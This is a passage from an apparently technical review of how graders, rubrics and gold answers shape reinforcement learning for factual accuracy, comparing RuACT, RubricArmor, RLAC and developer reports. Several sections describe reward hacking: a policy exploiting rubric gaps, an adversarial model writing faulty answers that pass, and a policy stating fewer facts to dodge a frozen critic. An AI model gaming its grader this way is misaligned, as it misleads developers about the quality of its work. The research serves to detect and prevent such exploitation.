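The drift-penalty formula supports this argument. With a penalty weight of 0.25, answers A, B, C and D from the original example end up with probabilities of about 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01, and the policy averages 0.90 on the four-fact rubric. If a coarse standard led the grader to swap the rewards of C and D, the average would fall by less than 0.01. Swapping the rewards of A and B would lower it to 0.79, a drop about 20 times as large, because training concentrates probability on the top answers.

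In GRPO, coarse criteria can also stop affecting training, because a criterion that every answer in a group meets, or that none meets, doesn't change the advantages. In a medical run with Qwen3-4B, *RuACT* (2026) found that every sampled answer met the criterion in 35.7% of cases and none met it in another 25.2%, so about three fifths of the judgements couldn't help rank the answers.

When all the answers pass a criterion, *RuACT* has a language model split it into finer ones, keeps those that some answers fail, and divides the original weight among them. For instance, "names adrenaline" might become "gives adrenaline before any other drug". The finer criteria raised agreement between the reward and an independent judge's quality ratings from 57.7% to 60.8%.

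When all the answers fail a criterion, the method adds that criterion to the instructions of a frozen copy of the policy. If an answer written with these instructions scores higher overall than every ordinary answer, the method trains the ordinary policy towards the copy's token probabilities. In a preliminary test, stating the criterion raised the share of answers that met it from 1.1% to 91.3%. This doesn't prove that the model already knew the missing content, because a criterion such as "gives the outer thigh as the site" contains the fact itself.

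This is useful for factual training because the text of the criterion influences the update, so the policy can learn something it never produced by chance. After training, the policy met 42.9% of the initially unmet criteria without help in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 35.0% under GRPO alone. The test used training questions, so it doesn't measure whether the learning carried over to other facts.

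### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before the policy learns to exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the capital of France whose rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor method starts from a rubric that a language model has written from the question alone. An attacker model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion despite a serious fault. The grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the faulty answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after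 three in a row without an accepted change.

Answer F would be a successful attack on the four-fact rubric. A repair might add a criterion that the answer must say to lay the patient flat. F would fail this criterion and G would earn some credit, so the repair would partly fix both problems.

The table compares RubricArmor with rubrics taken directly from a language model and with rubrics made by the Chasing the Tail method. The first two columns show how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score. The last two show results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after GRPO training on 2,000 user questions with the rubrics.

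| Rubrics | Average over nine sets | Knowledge questions | BiGGen-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight from a language model | 70.1% | 62.0% | 68.8 | 30.2% |
| Chasing the Tail | 74.0% | 72.4% | 71.6 | 31.9% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 74.0% | 72.1 | 33.6% |

Both methods beat rubrics taken directly from a language model by more than ten points on the knowledge questions, the set closest to factual grading, and scored within two points of each other. In training, RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, though often by less than a point. The training results don't show whether the policies became more factual, because BiGGen-Bench and AlpacaEval measure general quality.

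Having the attacker write deliberately bad answers that meet the rubric seems to matter. Average accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but didn't try to make them bad. The number of criteria barely changed over the rounds, rising from 4.4 to 4.7 on one set of tests, so the gains came mostly from sharper criteria rather than longer rubrics.

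Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes in confirming faults can end up in the rubric. Their method doesn't use a gold answer, which would be an obvious addition for factual training. Adding one would still leave gaps, because a policy could add any number of false claims, such as a wrong dose that a rubric checking the patient's posture won't catch.

### Looking for the likeliest error

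A critic that reads each finished answer doesn't need a list of possible errors in advance. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic is a language model that picks out one claim it predicts is wrong, and an outside checker looks that claim up. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is false, the policy gets 1 if it is true, and the other model gets 0. Both models train on these rewards.

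The aim is to reward only answers in which every claim is correct. Let $R(x,y,c)$ be 1 if claim $c$ in answer $y$ to question $x$ is correct and 0 otherwise. An answer is free of errors exactly when the lowest of these values is 1, so a critic that always found the worst claim would need only one check per answer. Training looks for

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

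Answer F shows why the critic has to be good at finding false claims. Three of F's seven claims are false, so a critic that picked a claim at random would catch an error 43% of the time. If an answer had one false claim among 30, the same critic would catch it only 3% of the time, and the policy would almost never be penalized for it.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to write short biographies, using 120 people as subjects for training and 50 for testing. The checker used Wikipedia as its source. The comparison method, FactTune-FS, checks every claim in every answer. The results below are for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies.

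| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| General-purpose reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Trained critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The trained critic removed about three quarters of the errors, and the number of correct facts rose slightly. It was only a little more accurate than checking every claim, and with 50 biographies that difference could be chance. However, it needed less than a fifth as many checks.

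The critic had to keep learning, because the policy learned to avoid the kinds of claim that a frozen critic tended to question. In a test with Qwen3-4B, the policy got a slightly higher share of its facts right with a frozen critic than with a trained one (82.5% against 81.7%). But it did this by stating fewer facts, with 17.8 correct ones per biography instead of 21.6. When random verdicts replaced the checker's, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, so a critic can't make up for an unreliable checker.

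These runs used DPO, though Wu and colleagues say GRPO could replace it. The reward also does not measure completeness, so Answer C, "Give adrenaline as soon as possible", would always earn 1 because its single claim is true. Fixing the number of sentences limited this problem in the biographies, but in ordinary use good answers vary in length. Comparison with a gold answer could check that the important facts are present, while the critic looks for false claims among the rest.

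## What AI developers report from their own training runs

Most of the experiments described so far used policies with fewer than 15 billion parameters, trained for a single study. Companies that build much larger models also train them with graders that receive gold answers, and some describe these graders in technical reports. Such a report is good evidence that the developer used the method, and it may also give the grader's accuracy on a sample the developer chose. But neither the method's use nor the grader's accuracy shows that the grader made the finished model more factual. Showing that would require a second training run that differs only in the grader.

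### Reward models that reason before the verdict

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares two reward models for mathematics. Both receive the question, the gold answer and the policy's response, and must recognise equivalent answers such as $a^2-4$ and $(a+2)(a-2)$. The scalar model outputs a single number and was trained on about 800,000 examples. The reasoning model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and was trained on a similar number of examples that included such reasoning. In manual spot checks, the scalar model was right about 84.4% of the time and the reasoning model 98.5%. Moonshot used the reasoning model in training.

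The difference could matter a lot on hard questions. Suppose each reward model is as likely to misjudge a right answer as a wrong one, and the policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time. Only about 5% of the answers that the scalar model accepts would be right, compared with about 40% for the reasoning model. The team gives no sample size for the spot checks, but even with 100 cases, a 14-point gap would be unlikely to be chance.

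DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had described a similar grader a month earlier but gave no accuracy figures. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a reward model checks whether a free-form response matches the gold answer. DeepSeek trained the reward model on data that included the reasoning behind each reward as well as the reward itself, and expected this to reduce reward hacking.

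ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) also describes two graders that compare a response with a gold answer. Seed-Verifier is a language model that applies human-written principles and answers "YES" or "NO". It sometimes changed its verdict on equivalent answers, such as $2^{19}$ and 524288. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons before giving its verdict, and ByteDance trained it by treating verification as a task with a checkable answer, like mathematics problems.

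| Grader | Reasons first | Accuracy | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, scalar | No | 84.4% | Manual spot checks |
| Kimi, reasoning | Yes | 98.5% | Manual spot checks |
| Seed-Verifier | No | 82.7% | 456 difficult cases labelled by people |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | Yes | 99.3% | The same 456 cases |

On the 456 cases, Seed-Verifier made about 79 mistakes and Seed-Thinking-Verifier made about 3. But ByteDance chose those cases because Seed-Verifier gave unstable verdicts on them, so they exaggerate the difference on ordinary answers. On training examples, Seed-Verifier scored above 98% and Seed-Thinking-Verifier scored above 99%. The two graders were also made differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

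Both developers' figures suggest that a grader judges mathematical equivalence better when it reasons first. The figures don't measure how much this improved the policy. Better grading may not produce a better policy, since in creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the more accurate reasoning judges usually trained worse policies.

### Few of these gold answers tested recall

The Kimi team removed questions that a model could answer without reasoning, so that the policy would not earn rewards for lucky guesses or bad reasoning. For general question-answering, the team had a model guess each answer directly eight times and dropped the question if any guess was right.

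For factual training, this filter removes some of the most useful questions. A model that recalls a fact correctly in 30% of attempts has a 94% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts, and the filter would then remove the question. Yet GRPO can train the model to recall such facts more reliably. The Qwen team at Alibaba used a similar filter when preparing its first set of reasoning examples, excluding questions that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could answer without written reasoning.

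ByteDance used gold answers mainly for mathematics, which made up over 80% of its science and mathematics problems. It grouped knowledge questions with creative writing, translation and role-playing, and scored this group with a reward model that compared two responses. That model was trained mostly on human preferences about tasks such as creative writing and summarisation, so it could give a high score to a confident, well-written false answer. The accuracy of Seed-Thinking-Verifier is therefore weak evidence of how ByteDance's model learned to answer factual questions.

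ByteDance's method of checking gold answers would also be useful for facts. Strong reasoning models answered each question several times. If their answers agreed with one another but not with the gold answer, or if they needed very little reasoning to reach a different answer, ByteDance treated the gold answer as suspect and had human experts check it. This catches many errors in mathematics, where independent solutions rarely reach the same wrong number. It is less reliable for facts, because several models may have learned the same false claim from the web, and the method won't flag that claim if it is also the gold answer.

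Kimi k1.5 and Seed1.5-Thinking aren't tests of standard GRPO either. The Kimi team's algorithm subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a single right answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65. Its drift penalty also compares the policy with the version at the start of each iteration instead of a fixed starting model, so drift can build up. For Seed1.5-Thinking, ByteDance drew on its own methods, VAPO (which uses a value network) and DAPO (which doesn't).

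### Gold answers for general questions

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a broader use of gold answers. Its last reinforcement learning stage covers more than 20 kinds of task and has three sources of reward:

- rules, for tasks such as following a required format;
- Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to score a response against a gold answer;
- a reward model trained on human preferences, which receives no gold answer.

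The Qwen team says the judge handles varied tasks without strict formatting and avoids rejecting correct answers that a rule would miss. Its description gives no accuracy figure for the judge, although the same model did well in the VerifyBench tests by Yan and colleagues. The team uses the preference-trained model for questions without gold answers and to make responses more engaging and helpful.

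The team also published scores for Qwen3-32B after successive stages of training. The table gives results with written reasoning switched on.

| Test | After reasoning training with GRPO | After further fine-tuning | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |

CounterFactQA is the team's own test of whether a model notices a false premise in a question and avoids inventing an answer. The score rose by 17.7 points, but 10.9 of them came from supervised fine-tuning, before the stage that used the judge. The remaining 6.8 came from a stage that combined all three rewards, including rewards meant to reduce hallucination when the model works from retrieved documents, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the judge with gold answers. The score on MMLU-Redux, a broad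 multiple-choice exam, barely changed, so there is no evidence in the table that the model gained knowledge.

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, extends gold answers to general chat, using a judge prompt that includes both the policy's response and a gold answer. Its reinforcement learning uses a method built on GRPO and also covers mathematics, code and instruction-following. The institute published scores for each stage of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, then continued the run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

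| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After the longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |

Of these benchmarks, PopQA is the closest to a test of recall. Its score fell by 5.1 points during reinforcement learning and by another point in the longer run, while competition mathematics scores kept improving. Repeated evaluations of the same model typically varied by about 0.16 points on PopQA, so measurement noise can't explain the fall. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the score fell by one point, from 24.7 to 23.7.

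When Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train recall directly, PopQA accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. Olmo 3's reward covered many other skills, and learning some of them may have made the policy worse at retrieving facts. But the published figure measures only accuracy, so Olmo 3's lower score could mean either that the model knows less or that it declines to answer more often.

### A policy that grades its own answers

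DeepSeek had changed its approach by *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained separate specialist models for different subjects, each with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. Rules and test cases scored the tasks that were easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single number with rubrics and a grader that writes out its judgement. The policy itself is this grader, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together.

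DeepSeek describes the scoring as "highly robust" and reports that the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. In describing the grader, DeepSeek doesn't give an error rate or specify whether the rubrics are based on gold answers.

When the policy also serves as the grader, a policy that writes that adrenaline goes into the upper arm will probably accept the same mistake when grading, unless the rubric names the outer thigh. Training the two roles together could also help, since learning to recognise unsupported claims while grading may make the policy less likely to write them. Testing the grader separately on answers labelled by people could show which effect is stronger.

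The released model learned from the specialists through another step. It wrote its own responses, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of more than ten specialists $E_i$ by reducing

$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of each specialist and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. This replaced a final stage of mixed reinforcement learning. A grader's effect on facts, good or bad, therefore reaches the released model only if a specialist learned it and the final model then copied it.

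### Reward hacking in developers' accounts

Developers often cite reward hacking as a reason for their design choices. The Qwen team recommends well-designed rules to guard against it, and the Kimi team filtered out guessable questions for the same reason. ByteDance says Seed-Thinking-Verifier "significantly alleviates" it, among other problems, and argues that detailed reasoning makes loopholes harder to exploit. These claims are plausible and come from people who have watched large runs, but the teams don't support them with the kind of measurement that Mahmoud and colleagues made, which counted how much newly earned credit was false.

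*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, on factual questions, weaker judges may accept very long but incorrect responses, which would teach the policy to write them. In the paper's training runs, a judge compared each response with the gold answer using the grading instructions from SimpleQA. Only a correct answer earned a reward, so this training favoured guessing over abstention.

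### Why the effect on facts is hard to isolate

A new model usually differs from the last one in its training text, size, architecture and every later stage of training. DeepSeek reports that its V3.2 base model scored 28.3% on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and its V4-Pro base model scored 55.2%. On FACTS Parametric, another test of stored knowledge, they scored 27.1% and 62.6%. These gains came before any reinforcement learning, so someone who compared only the finished models could easily credit them to a new grader by mistake.

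Model size probably explains much of that gain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on almost as much text as the Pro version but has 284 billion parameters, compared with Pro's 1.6 trillion, and its base model scored just 30.1% on SimpleQA Verified.

The Qwen team and the Allen Institute each compared stages of a single model, so differences between base models don't affect their comparisons. But several rewards and kinds of training data changed at the same time. To isolate the grader's effect, a developer would have to train the same checkpoint on the same questions, once with each of two graders, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on new factual questions.

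One pair of runs might not be enough to compare two graders. ByteDance notes that reinforcement learning for reasoning models is so unstable that two runs sometimes differ by as much as 10 points. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 4 points and a better grader raised factual accuracy by 3, the developer would need about 14 runs with each grader for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Testing also takes a lot of compute. The Allen Institute used between 10% and 20% of its computing budget for evaluation while developing the recipe for its 7-billion-parameter model.

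Developers sometimes run controlled comparisons when the result affects their own costs. The Qwen team improved the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint in two separate runs, one using reinforcement learning and the other training it to imitate a larger model's token probabilities on the small model's own responses. Both runs used only mathematics and code questions.

| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, best of 64 attempts | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
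|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 90.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Imitation of a larger model | 74.4 | 93.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning made the model answer correctly more often but didn't increase the share of problems it could solve in 64 attempts. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar result with an older model. Imitation did better on every measure and used about a tenth of the computing time. This gave the team a practical reason to train its smaller models by imitation, but the team didn't vary the grader or test recall of facts in this comparison.
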